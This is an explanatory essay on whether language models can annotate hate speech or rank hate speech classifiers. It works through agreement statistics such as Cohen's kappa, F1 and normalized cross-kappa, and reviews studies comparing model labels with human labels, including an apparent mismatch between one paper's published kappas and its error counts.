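# Can language models evaluate what they cannot annotate? Evidence from hate speech detection

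## Hate speech labels, and the difference between annotating and evaluating

Hate speech detection means automatically deciding whether a text, usually a social media post, attacks people for belonging to a group. Definitions vary. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) defines hate speech as derogatory or humiliating language that promotes violence, discrimination or hostility towards people because of attributes such as race, religion, ethnicity or gender. Platforms carry more posts than moderators can read, so they rely on classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories such as "hate" and "not hate". Researchers train classifiers on examples labelled by people and test them on other such examples. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so since 2023 many researchers have tried using large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT,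 instead. How well these models can replace human labellers depends partly on what the labels are for.

### How a post gets its label

An annotator, or rater, is a person or a model that assigns a label to a single text. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) followed a fairly standard procedure with human annotators. They collected posts from Twitter and from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, by searching for terms from earlier hate speech studies. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid online tasks, gave 621 of them a trial round of 20 posts, and kept 253. Three workers then read each post and labeled it hateful, offensive or normal. If at least two chose the same label, it became the post's official label, or human majority label. The researchers set aside the 919 posts that received three different labels.

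They trained several classifiers on 80% of the remaining posts, used 10% to adjust settings, and tested on the last 10%. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the majority label. By that measure, BERT, a language model from Google that researchers often adapt for classification, got 69.0% of the test posts right, compared with 62.7% and 59.5% for two older neural networks, CNN-GRU and BiRNN. The majority labels were used for both training and scoring, with no independent check on whether they were correct.

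An invented post reads, "Hostel for asylum seekers opened on our road in March. Two bikes gone since. Just saying." One annotator labels it hate because it accuses asylum seekers of theft without evidence, and "just saying" is a common way to insinuate. Another labels it not hate because the writer mentions two events, uses no slur and doesn't call for any action. A third wants to know whose bikes they were, what the thread was about, and whether the account posts such things every day. With only the text, the third annotator could reasonably choose either label, and that choice decides the majority. The finished dataset then gives the post the same label as either a death threat or a harmless post, with no record of the disagreement.

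*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) describes eight kinds of consideration that people use to judge whether something is hate speech, drawn from interviews and card-sorting with hate speech researchers. They include who is speaking and who the target is, the content and its context, the speaker's intentions, and the effect of the words. An annotator looking at an isolated post has to guess at several of these.

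Labels also depend on who the annotators are. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration that six people labelled, three of them Muslim immigrants in the UK and three from a control group. Whenever each group was unanimous but the two groups disagreed, it was the immigrants who saw hate and the control group who did not. Separate panels drawn from each group would have given those tweets unanimous but opposite labels. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that novice annotators who thought of a group as competent were more sensitive to hate speech against it and disagreed less about it.

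Majority voting hides disagreement among annotators. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the individual votes in HateXplain and found that 42.6% of all disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or offensive. A BERT classifier they trained on majority labels was about 80% accurate on posts where the annotators had agreed and about 58% accurate where they had not. Some labels may also be mistakes. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reread 597 HateXplain test posts on which a classifier had contradicted the majority label, and considered 335 of them problematic. This is not an error rate for the dataset, because they reread only contested posts, but 335 is already about a sixth of the 1,922 posts in the test sample.

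### Three datasets that keep the individual votes

A detailed comparison of models with people requires each annotator's label, and few public datasets provide these in a usable form. Piot and colleagues started from two large collections that combine 36 English and 10 Spanish datasets, and identified four with individual labels. They dropped one because it had six annotators per post and they wanted exactly three. The table shows the other three as they used them, with every label reduced to hate or not hate.

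| Dataset | Language | Source of the texts | Posts | Unanimous posts | Majority label "hate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | English | Twitter, Gab | 20,109 | 69% | 29.5% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | English | YouTube, Reddit, Twitter | 9,133 | 70% | 25.6% |
| DETESTS | Spanish | News comments, Twitter | 9,906 | 87% | 26.3% |

Reducing HateXplain's three labels to two turned "offensive" into "not hate". The only remaining boundary therefore runs between hateful and offensive posts, where Muhumuza and colleagues found much of the disagreement. The merger also gives a majority label to posts that had none. A post with one vote each for hateful, offensive and normal now counts as not hate by two votes to one.

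Measuring Hate Speech started from dissatisfaction with yes-or-no labels. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, wanted a continuous scale that runs from supportive speech through neutral remarks to calls for genocide. Annotators therefore answered ten questions about each comment, on matters such as insult, dehumanization and violence, and one of the ten asked outright about hate speech. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, give the original size as 50,070 comments and 11,143 MTurk workers. After removing people who had, for instance, rushed the task or answered erratically, Sachdeva and colleagues were left with 39,565 comments and 8,472 annotators. (The *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* puts the annotators in the public release at 7,912.)

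Each worker labelled 20 ordinary comments plus six from a small shared reference set, so the number of labels per comment ranges from one to 815. Piot and colleagues kept only comments with exactly three labels and dropped any that had drawn an "unclear" answer. This makes the comparison clean, but it also removes comments that people openly hesitated over, which probably makes human agreement on the rest look a little better. *Rating the Raters* (2026) has since used the same ten questions to measure language models as raters.

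The Spanish dataset needs a larger caveat because its labels mark stereotypes about immigrants rather than hate speech. In *Overview of DETESTS-Dis at IberLEF 2024*, Schmeisser-Nieto, Pastells and colleagues (2024) had a linguistics researcher and two trained students label whether each text contained such a stereotype. The 9,906 texts are the training portion of their data and consist of 5,629 sentences from comments on news articles and 4,277 tweets, most of them replies in threads about anti-immigrant hoaxes. One of their examples of a stereotype is a complaint that illegal immigrants have more rights than Spaniards, which many readers would call prejudiced but not hate speech. A model asked "is this hate speech?" could correctly answer no and still be marked wrong here.

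### Agreement, accuracy and order

The statistics in this field mostly come out of one small table. Suppose a language model labels 100 posts that already have a human majority label, with these results:

| | Model: hate | Model: not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: hate | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Majority: not hate | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two sides give the same label to 85 posts, so item-level agreement is 85%. That sounds high, but a model that answered "not hate" to everything would agree on 70 without reading a word. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It asks how much agreement two annotators would reach if each labelled at random while keeping their own overall rate of "hate". Here they would both say "hate" on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of posts and both say "not hate" on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, or 60% together. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the annotators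 actually fill:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The model that never flags anything has a kappa of exactly 0, despite its 70% agreement. Real data can show a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) lists a dataset of 4,000 Spanish tweets whose annotators agreed 88% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.44. Two other Spanish datasets on the same list have kappas of 0.43 and 0.59. Kennedy and colleagues note that agreement on hate speech is typically lower than on simpler matters such as sentiment.

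Precision and recall treat one side as the answer key. Precision is the share of the model's "hate" labels that the majority confirms, 20 of 25, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the majority's hate posts that the model finds, 20 of 30, or 0.67. A model can buy recall by flagging nearly everything, and precision by flagging only the most blatant posts, so researchers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

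F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73

F1 excludes the 65 posts that neither side marked as hate. This suits a task where the rare class is the one that matters, but it also makes F1 depend heavily on how many posts the answer key marks as hate.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. With three, researchers can average it over the pairs or use Fleiss's kappa, which takes any fixed number of labels per post. Fleiss's kappa estimates chance agreement from one pooled rate of "hate" instead of a separate rate for each annotator. This makes little difference in the table above (0.624 against 0.625), but it matters when annotators differ in how readily they flag posts. For the model that never flags, the pooled rate is 15%, expected agreement rises to 74.5%, and Fleiss's kappa is −0.18, while Cohen's is 0. Krippendorff's alpha (α) pools in the same way, but it can also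 be used with missing labels, varying numbers of annotators per post, and ordered scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones.

Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain's original three categories and describe it as much higher than in other hate speech datasets. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) gives 0.42 for the same dataset. For DETESTS, Schmeisser-Nieto and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.75 for the tweets and 0.57 for the news comments. The vote counts in their paper roughly match the figure for the tweets but give about 0.76 for the comments. According to the dataset's card, *DETESTS Dis*, annotators discussed disagreements with a senior colleague to decide the final labels. Perhaps some individual votes changed during these discussions, in which case part of the high agreement comes from discussion and not from three independent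 readings.

Kendall's tau (τ) compares two rankings of classifiers rather than labels on individual posts. Suppose four classifiers have F1 scores of 0.80, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.60 against human labels, and 0.52, 0.55, 0.47 and 0.31 against a language model's labels. Of the six possible pairs of classifiers, five are in the same order both times and one, the top two, has swapped. Tau is the number of matching pairs minus the number of swapped pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The scores against the language model's labels are all far too low, but this doesn't affect tau because it depends only on order. For the same reason, swapping two near-equal classifiers lowers tau as much as swapping a good one with a bad one next to it in the ranking. With only three classifiers, a single swap between neighbours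 lowers tau from 1 to 0.33.

### The claim of 2023

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) popularized the case for replacing human annotators. The study gave MTurk workers and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the same instructions for annotating 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks covered relevance, topic, stance and framing. Judged against labels from trained political science students, the model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the MTurk workers on average. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price.

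The result was striking but narrower than the title suggests. None of the tasks was hate speech detection, and the researchers counted accuracy only on texts where both trained annotators had agreed. That is a sensible way to get a firm answer key, but it excludes texts like the hostel-and-bikes example. The researchers also reported that two runs of the model at its default setting gave the same label for 91% of texts, while trained annotators agreed with each other on 79% and MTurk workers on 56%. But comparing two runs of one model is like asking the same person twice, so the 91% doesn't show that the labels were correct.

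*A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) cites further favourable results, in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one of three tasks and matched them on the other two, and GPT-4 beat human annotators at labelling political tweets. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues raised doubts in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators? Sometimes* (2023). By the end of 2025, Piot and colleagues took the accumulated evidence to show that language models could not yet replace people on tasks that require social or contextual interpretation, including those involving hate speech.

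### Labelling a post and ranking classifiers

That argument is about annotating, where the aim is to give each post the label that people would give it. A moderation team deciding whether to delete the bicycle post needs such a label. A researcher with three classifiers and no human labels may instead need to know which classifier is best. If human labels would rank classifier A above B and B above C, any set of labels that produces the same ranking will do, however many individual posts it gets wrong. A model whose labels or verdicts are used to score other systems is called a judge, a term that also covers models that grade whether another model's answers are true. Piot and colleagues argue that some language models can judge hate speech classifiers even though they annotate hate speech badly.

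A judge that mislabels many posts can still rank two classifiers correctly. Suppose classifier A matches the human majority on 90 of 100 posts and classifier B on 80. The judge's labels then replace the majority's as the answer key, and 30 of them are wrong, spread evenly so that they affect 30% of each classifier's correct answers and 30% of its mistakes. A keeps credit for 63 of its 90 correct answers. It also gains undeserved credit for 3 of its 10 mistakes, because with only two labels available, the judge and the classifier must agree when both are wrong. A therefore scores 66, while B scores 56 plus 6, or 62. Both scores are well below the true ones, but A is still ahead. Its lead has shrunk from ten points to four, so the researcher would need a larger test set to be confident that the lead is real.

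Ranking the classifiers correctly depends on their errors falling evenly across the posts the judge gets right and wrong. Suppose B is closely related to the judge, and all 20 of its mistakes are on posts the judge also gets wrong. B then agrees with the judge on those 20 posts and on the 70 the judge gets right, so it scores 90. A, whose errors have no special connection with the judge's, stays at 66. The judge mislabels 30 posts in both cases, but in the second it gives the worse classifier a much higher score.

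## Studies that compare model labels with human labels post by post

In the first of two experiments, Piot and colleagues measured how many posts real models mislabel in the three datasets described above. They used three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Mistral Nemo from Mistral AI and NVIDIA, and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1. "8B" stands for eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; the largest model in the same Llama series has 405 billion. To save computing resources, all three ran in 4-bit quantized form, which stores the parameters at low precision. Piot and colleagues chose three models to mirror the three human annotators. However, the models are less independent than three people would be, because the DeepSeek model is Llama 3.1 8B further trained on text generated by the full DeepSeek-R1.

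Each model received a short written instruction, or prompt, that described it as a content moderation system and asked it to answer "True" if the message contained hate speech and "False" if it did not. The prompt gave no definition of hate speech and no examples. The software limited each answer to a single token (a word or piece of a word), which had to be "True" or "False". This guaranteed a usable label for every post, but it also prevented the models from working through difficult posts before answering. The restriction suits the DeepSeek model especially poorly, since its extra training came from a model built for reasoning.

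The table gives the resulting kappas, averaged over people where several are involved.

| Comparison | DETESTS | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with each other | 0.784 | 0.510 | 0.501 |
| One person with the other two | 0.838 | 0.468 | 0.481 |
| Nemo with the human majority | 0.309 | 0.343 | 0.296 |
| Llama with the human majority | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| DeepSeek with the human majority | 0.042 | 0.005 | −0.017 |

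Nemo's figures here are slightly inflated because it was compared with the majority label of three people, which is more stable than the two-person consensus used for each human. Piot and colleagues also compared Nemo with the same pairs of people, which gives kappas of about 0.30, 0.24 and 0.22. By this measure, Nemo agrees with people roughly half as well as another person does on the English datasets, and about a third as well on the Spanish one. The Spanish gap is hard to interpret because the DETESTS labels mark stereotypes, not hate speech.

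Llama and DeepSeek agree with the human labels at close to chance level on all three datasets. They agree more with each other, with kappas of 0.42, 0.60 and 0.41, as one might expect of two models with the same origin. Those two can outvote Nemo, so a majority vote of the three models does no better than Llama alone on the English data. The models score higher, at 0.36 to 0.41, on a measure that allows for disagreement within each group, which the next section explains. Piot and colleagues concluded that Nemo captures something meaningful about how people label and that Llama and DeepSeek are unreliable annotators of hate speech.

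### Error counts that do not fit the kappas

Piot and colleagues also counted the models' errors on HateXplain by type. Llama missed 2,794 posts that the human majority considered hateful and wrongly flagged 691 that the majority had labelled not hate. DeepSeek missed 2,896 and wrongly flagged 447. Nemo mostly made the opposite error, missing only 620 hateful posts but wrongly flagging 7,175 others.

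A moderation team that relied on Llama would leave up nearly half the hateful posts, while one that relied on Nemo would take down about half of the posts that aren't hateful. Some of Nemo's false alarms may occur because the prompt didn't specify that merely offensive posts count as not hate in this study. Piot and colleagues don't report how many of the 7,175 posts were merely offensive, so the size of this effect is unknown.

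The counts also contradict the kappas. HateXplain has 20,109 posts in this experiment, of which 29.49%, or 5,930, have the majority label "hate". If the error counts cover all of them, Llama's results fill in as follows:

| | Llama: hate | Llama: not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: hate | 3,136 | 2,794 | 5,930 |
| Majority: not hate | 691 | 13,488 | 14,179 |
| Total | 3,827 | 16,282 | 20,109 |

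Llama and the majority agree on 3,136 + 13,488 = 16,624 posts, or 82.67%. The majority says "hate" 29.49% of the time and Llama 19.03%, so chance agreement is 0.2949 × 0.1903 + 0.7051 × 0.8097 = 0.6270. That gives

κ = (0.8267 − 0.6270) / (1 − 0.6270) = 0.535

The published kappa for the same comparison is 0.029. The same calculation for the other models gives these results:

| | Hate missed | Wrongly flagged | Kappa from the counts | Published kappa |
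|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2,794 | 691 | 0.535 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek | 2,896 | 447 | 0.546 | 0.005 |
| Nemo | 620 | 7,175 | 0.295 | 0.343 |
| Majority of the three | 2,819 | 594 | 0.542 | 0.029 |

The published kappas suggest that only Nemo is of any use as an annotator, but by the counts it is clearly the worst of the three models. Based on the counts, Llama and DeepSeek would agree with the human majority at about 0.54, similar to the 0.51 between two people.

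A misprint in one table is unlikely, because a separate table of pairwise kappas also shows Llama and DeepSeek near zero against each human annotator. The error counts may cover only some of the posts, which could explain Llama's kappa but not Nemo's. Any subset would still include Nemo's 7,795 errors, and leaving out posts it labelled correctly only lowers its kappa, so no subset of these posts would give it a kappa above about 0.30.

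Piot and colleagues also report a Fleiss's kappa of −0.032 among the three models on HateXplain, which does not fit the error counts. By those counts, Llama flagged 19% of posts, DeepSeek 17% and Nemo 62%. Combining these rates with the published kappas for each pair of models gives a Fleiss's kappa of about +0.09. To reach −0.032 with Nemo's rate unchanged, Llama and DeepSeek would have to flag only 7% or 8% of posts. The kappas and the error counts therefore probably come from different sets of labels, for instance from two runs or two ways of reading the models' output.

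It is still unclear which set is correct. The abstract of the version that Piot and colleagues presented at the LREC conference in May 2026 keeps the original conclusion but gives no figures that would settle the question. Their code is public, so someone could find out by recomputing both the kappas and the counts from a single file of labels.

The claim in the paper's title that models "cannot annotate" rests on these kappas. If the counts are correct, two of the three models agreed with the majority label on HateXplain about as consistently as people agree with each other, and the contrast between bad annotators and good judges largely disappears on that dataset. If the kappas are correct, the error analysis describes labels that the rest of the study didn't use. Piot and colleagues published no such counts for the other two datasets, so the near-zero kappas there can't be checked in the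 same way. Whichever is correct, Nemo's kappa on HateXplain is about 0.3, well below human agreement.

### Seventeen models on Bangla comments

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested far more models on a harder version of the task. They collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. Three graduate students chose one of six labels for each comment by majority vote: offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. The 17 models ranged from the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were strong in early 2025 but are now several generations old.

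Agreement with the students was mostly poor. GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.42 and a kappa of 0.42 when the prompt gave it the identity of a politician. Every prompt in the main test assigned the model an identity, such as "female", "Muslim" or "artist", and the researchers checked whether the label changed when they replaced the identity with its opposite. Switching between "journalist" and "not journalist" changed 31% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels, while switching between "female" and "not female" changed fewer than 1% of the labels from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba. The comments stayed the same, so a large change means that the labels depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

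Hasan and colleagues sorted the models into three classes and placed none in the top one, "human-like". To qualify, a model needed an F1 and a kappa of at least 0.85, among other criteria. The researchers say they based their thresholds on a separate study in which 55 people labelled 100 comments, but a kappa of 0.85 would be exceptional in this field. On HateXplain, pairs of people reach only about 0.5, even with just two labels. The models' low F1 scores are therefore better evidence of weak annotation than their failure to reach the top class.

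Some of the difficulty came from the choice of labels. When the researchers cut the list of labels from six to two for the smallest model in each family, scores rose, and removing "offensive" helped the most. A model that confuses "offensive" with "harmful" makes an error on the six-label test but would still answer a yes-or-no question about hate correctly.

Hasan and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not reliably better. Qwen 2.5 7B was in the middle class, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the lowest. However, models from different companies differ in more than size, and the sizes given for the OpenAI and Google models are approximate. Within the Llama family, only the largest model, at 70B, reached the middle class. The three smaller ones, including the Llama 3.1 8B that Piot and colleagues used, did not. The 8B DeepSeek model also appears in both studies.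 Hasan and colleagues put it in the middle class, but elsewhere they list it among the models that were weak at both labelling and explaining.

The models' explanations did not reliably show whether their labels were correct. Most models gave reasons that closely resembled the students', even when they chose the wrong label. The similarity scores were above 0.94, though Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that these measures tend to score almost everything highly. A researcher who spot-checks a model's labels by reading its reasons could therefore easily trust the labels too much.

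### GPT-5-mini on text written by machines

Results look much better in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026). Shen and colleagues published the original HateBench benchmark in 2025 to test whether hate speech detectors work on text generated by language models. To repeat the study with newer models, Becker and colleagues had to label 16,524 new texts. They couldn't do this by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning switched on and a dedicated prompt for judging.

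They first checked GPT-5-mini against the human labels in the original HateBench. It matched the human label for 86.4% of the texts, missing 270 hateful texts and wrongly flagging 748, with an F1 of 0.865 for the hate label. Its kappa, calculated from the published counts, is roughly 0.73, higher than the agreement between people on either of the English datasets above.

Becker and colleagues then labelled 900 of the new texts themselves, 100 from each of nine models, and found an F1 of 0.846. This score is slightly inflated because GPT-5-mini had failed to give a valid label for 124 of the new texts, and the researchers included their own labels for those texts in the comparison.

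GPT-5-mini is newer than any model in the other two studies, but it was also tested on different kinds of text. The texts were generated from six prompts, three negative and three positive or neutral, repeated for 34 identity groups, so each was about a named group. Social media posts, by contrast, are often replies in arguments that an annotator can't see. Shen and colleagues had already found that TweetHate, a conventional hate speech classifier, reached an F1 of 0.864 on the same benchmark, practically the same as GPT-5-mini, so the texts are probably fairly easy to classify.

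GPT-5-mini's agreement with human labels also varied with the source of the text. Its label differed from the human label on 6% of texts from GPT-3.5 and 29% of those from OPT, an older model from Meta. Becker and colleagues note that smaller models sometimes produced rambling or nonsensical text, and it is hard to say which label is correct for nonsense.

The share of hateful texts also affects F1. About 46% of the original HateBench texts are hateful, against 29% in HateXplain. GPT-5-mini caught 92% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 18% of the others. At the same rates but with HateXplain's share of hateful texts, its F1 would drop from 0.865 to about 0.78, because there would be more harmless texts to flag by mistake. This is still well above the 0.64 calculated from Llama's error counts on HateXplain, so the difference in the share of hateful texts explains only part of the gap.

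### Definitions, examples and model size

Piot and colleagues deliberately kept their prompt simple and didn't vary its wording, so their results can't show whether Llama and DeepSeek would do better with a definition of hate speech. A definition seems an obvious addition, especially for a dataset that separates hateful posts from offensive ones.

*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a student paper from Delft University of Technology, compares results across several definitions of hate speech. Overall performance hardly changed with the definition, but the errors on individual posts differed substantially. Two prompts with the same F1 can therefore assign different labels to many of the same posts. These differences may not matter for a rough count of hateful posts, but they do matter for decisions about whether to delete a particular post. Other errors persisted under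 every definition, mostly on posts that depended on context, while explicit hate was usually labeled correctly. If missing context causes these persistent errors, better instructions probably won't help much.

There is some evidence that including labelled examples in the prompt helps. Hasan and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt on their gender-related comments, from a one-line instruction to detailed instructions with labelled examples. The labels from some models, including Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo, depended heavily on the prompt. The 70B DeepSeek model and o1 were stable, with F1 above 0.75 and kappa above 0.85 on all four prompts. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the main test, where the same DeepSeek model's F1 for the "female" identity was reported only as above 0.44, so the stability is more credible than the exact scores.

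Training a model on the task doesn't always produce high agreement either. In *Mute Cods*, Laken, Marino and colleagues (2026) had domain experts label 5,750 Telegram messages in five languages, taken from channels known for conspiracy theories and extremism. The researchers tested six models without giving them examples and trained three more on the labelled messages. The best F1 for hate speech among the nine models was 0.734, and the experts agreed with each other only moderately.

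None of the studies by Piot, Hasan or Becker and their colleagues isolates the effect of model size or of the prompt on ordinary English posts. GPT-5-mini got better results, but it is also a newer model and had a longer prompt, room to reason and easier texts. Giving Llama 3.1 8B and a current frontier model the same HateXplain posts, each with and without the dataset's own definition, would separate these effects fairly cheaply, since Becker and colleagues budgeted just $15 for running their judge. Until then, the low agreement that Piot and colleagues found is evidence about small models answering a bare question in one word, and is hard to generalize to language models as a whole.

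### What agreement on single posts can show

Agreement with human labels estimates how often a model's labels will differ from those of the people it replaces, and the error counts show in which direction. However, a single kappa combines two kinds of disagreement that need different fixes.

A large part of Nemo's shortfall on HateXplain may come from a low bar for calling a post hateful, and the rest from errors in ranking the posts by how hateful they are. Even if Nemo had ranked every post the majority called hateful above every other post, flagging the top 62% instead of the top 29% would have given it a kappa of only 0.41, because it would have caught all the hate but also flagged many other posts. Its actual kappa, calculated from the error counts, is 0.295. If Nemo had given each post a score, researchers could have tested a higher bar, but it only answered True or False. *Rating the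 Raters* uses a Rasch model, which estimates a rater's strictness separately, and a later section covers its findings.

False positives and false negatives in the same dataset can also partly cancel out in the totals. *LLMs as annotators* (Zhao, Siro and Hollink, 2026) tested how well models mark contentious language in historical material. The models caught openly harmful expressions, but they flagged identity-related and colonial terms too often and missed words used figuratively or in a shifted sense. A model that makes both kinds of error could flag about the right amount of contentious language overall, even if many of the passages it flags are the wrong ones.

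Some of HateXplain's majority labels are doubtful, so a disagreement also does not show whether the model or the label is wrong. A model that matched every label would reproduce their mistakes. In a student project at Sciences Po Paris, Forster, Quintino Gouveia and colleagues (2026) relabelled 500 HateXplain posts themselves before giving them to Claude and Grok, and the human annotators agreed only moderately.

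The same model can look good or bad depending on whose labels it is compared with. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied how speakers express feelings and judgements in TED talks, a task unrelated to hate speech but similarly subjective. Twenty-four linguistics students labelled the sentences, two to each talk, and an experienced researcher labelled a sample of 440. Agreement among the students was low. The models agreed best with the experienced researcher, and one reached an F1 of 0.77 after further training. They would have looked considerably worse if they had been compared only with the students.

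## Measures that allow for disagreement among people

Comparing a model with the majority label treats every departure from the majority as the same error. In HateXplain, people split two to one on 31% of the posts. A model that gives the minority label on one of these posts receives the same penalty as one that contradicts three people who all agreed. Piot and colleagues criticize kappa for assuming a single objective truth and penalizing all disagreement equally. The models might therefore score better on a measure that accounts for human disagreement.

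The objection applies more to comparisons with a majority than to kappa itself. Cohen's kappa between two people can be calculated without treating either as correct, and the measure that Piot and colleagues used instead is based on it. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) introduced that measure in *Cross-replication Reliability* to address a different problem. Researchers often want a kappa of at least 0.6 before they trust a dataset, but crowd workers judging whether online discussions are toxic typically reach only 0.2 to 0.4. Wong and colleagues proposed having a second group label the same items and using its results as the baseline instead of a fixed threshold.

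### Cross-kappa and its correction

Cross-replication reliability (xRR) starts by pairing every label from one group with every label from the other. Suppose two of three people and one of three models call a post hateful. Of the nine person–model pairs, two agree on "hate", two agree on "not hate" and five disagree, so observed disagreement on this post is 5/9. Averaging over all posts gives the observed disagreement for the dataset. Expected disagreement is the same average when the two labels can come from any two posts. If people flag 30% of posts and models 25%, it is 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.40. Cross-kappa compares the two:

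κx = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

If observed disagreement averages 0.30, cross-kappa is 1 − 0.30/0.40 = 0.25. With one rater in each group, it is simply Cohen's kappa. Up to this point the measure is no more lenient than kappa. The allowance for disagreement comes from dividing by the geometric mean of the two groups' internal agreement, or inter-rater reliability (IRR):

normalized κx = κx / √(IRR of group 1 × IRR of group 2)

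Wong and colleagues tried this on facial expressions in videos, labelled by crowd workers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For awe, cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was only about 0.12, so the normalized value was 0.69. Workers in the two cities had similar views of awe, but it was hard to recognize in both. For contentment, agreement was fairly high within Mexico City (0.45) and Kuala Lumpur (0.64), but cross-kappa between them was slightly below zero, which means workers in each city had a consistent idea of contentment that workers in the other didn't share.

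The division comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 dealt with a similar problem for correlations. Errors in measuring two quantities make the correlation between them look weaker than it is. Spearman estimated the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two groups hold identical views but reliability within each is 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 and the corrected one is 1. Wong and colleagues replaced the observed correlation with cross-kappa because the two are closely related. For yes-or-no labels, Cohen's kappa equals the correlation when both raters flag equally often. Across 31 labels and three pairs of cities, normalized cross-kappa and Spearman's corrected correlation had a correlation of 0.99.

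Normalized cross-kappa estimates how closely the two groups' average labels would match if each group had very many raters. Spearman's correction assumes that measurement errors are unrelated, and Wong and colleagues also assume that raters within a group are interchangeable.

### The corrected scores of the three models

Piot and colleagues treated their three models as one group and the three human annotators as the other. The first three rows below are their published figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

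| | DETESTS | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people | 0.784 | 0.510 | 0.501 |
| Agreement among models | 0.195 | 0.244 | 0.174 |
| Normalized cross-kappa | 0.357 | 0.412 | 0.411 |
| Cross-kappa before division | 0.140 | 0.145 | 0.121 |
| Cross-kappa divided by human agreement only | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

They concluded that the models are less reliable than people and disagree with each other about individual posts, but partly capture human patterns. On HateXplain, however, much of the apparent similarity comes from that disagreement. If the models had agreed with each other as much as people do (0.51), the same cross-kappa of 0.145 would have given a normalized value of 0.28. With an agreement of 0.10 it would have given 0.64, and with about 0.04 it would have given 1, the score for a perfect replication.

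This division is reasonable when raters disagree because of random noise, since noise also lowers cross-kappa and the division corrects for that. But Piot and colleagues ran the models with random sampling turned off, so each should give the same answer every time. If coin flips replaced the answers from Llama and DeepSeek, the group's average kappa with people would hardly change, because those two models contribute almost nothing to it. Agreement within the group would fall to about zero, though, and the normalized score would become enormous or undefined.

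Most of the agreement behind the normalized value of 0.412 comes from Nemo, whose kappas with the three people are 0.32, 0.31 and 0.31. Llama's are 0.02 or 0.03, and DeepSeek's are practically zero. The average of all nine is 0.113, which would give a normalized value of 0.32. The published value is higher, probably because cross-kappa adds up disagreements before dividing, which gives more weight to pairs with high expected disagreement. Nemo flags far more posts than people do, so its pairs get the most weight. With plausible flagging rates, this weighting gives a normalized value between 0.40 and 0.43.

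Weighting the models' agreement with each other in the same way would lower it from 0.244 to between 0.12 and 0.17, and raise the normalized value to about 0.5 or 0.6. The same labels can thus produce 0.32, 0.41 or nearly 0.6, depending on how the kappas are averaged. Nemo alone, treated as perfectly consistent with itself, would score 0.313/√0.510 = 0.44. The group's score therefore mostly reflects Nemo and gives little information about Llama or DeepSeek. These calculations assume the published kappas are correct, although they conflict with the published error counts.

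The problem is clearer in Fleiss's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from a pooled flagging rate and so makes sense only if the raters flag about equally often. For the human annotators, it matches the average Cohen's kappa to three decimal places on all three datasets. For the models on HateXplain, it is −0.032, while the average Cohen's kappa is 0.244. These kappas fit flagging rates of 62% for Nemo and about 7.5% for each of the other models. The pooled rate is then 26%, which implies 61.8% agreement by chance. The pairwise kappas imply that two models agree on only 60.6% of posts on average, so Fleiss's kappa is slightly negative.

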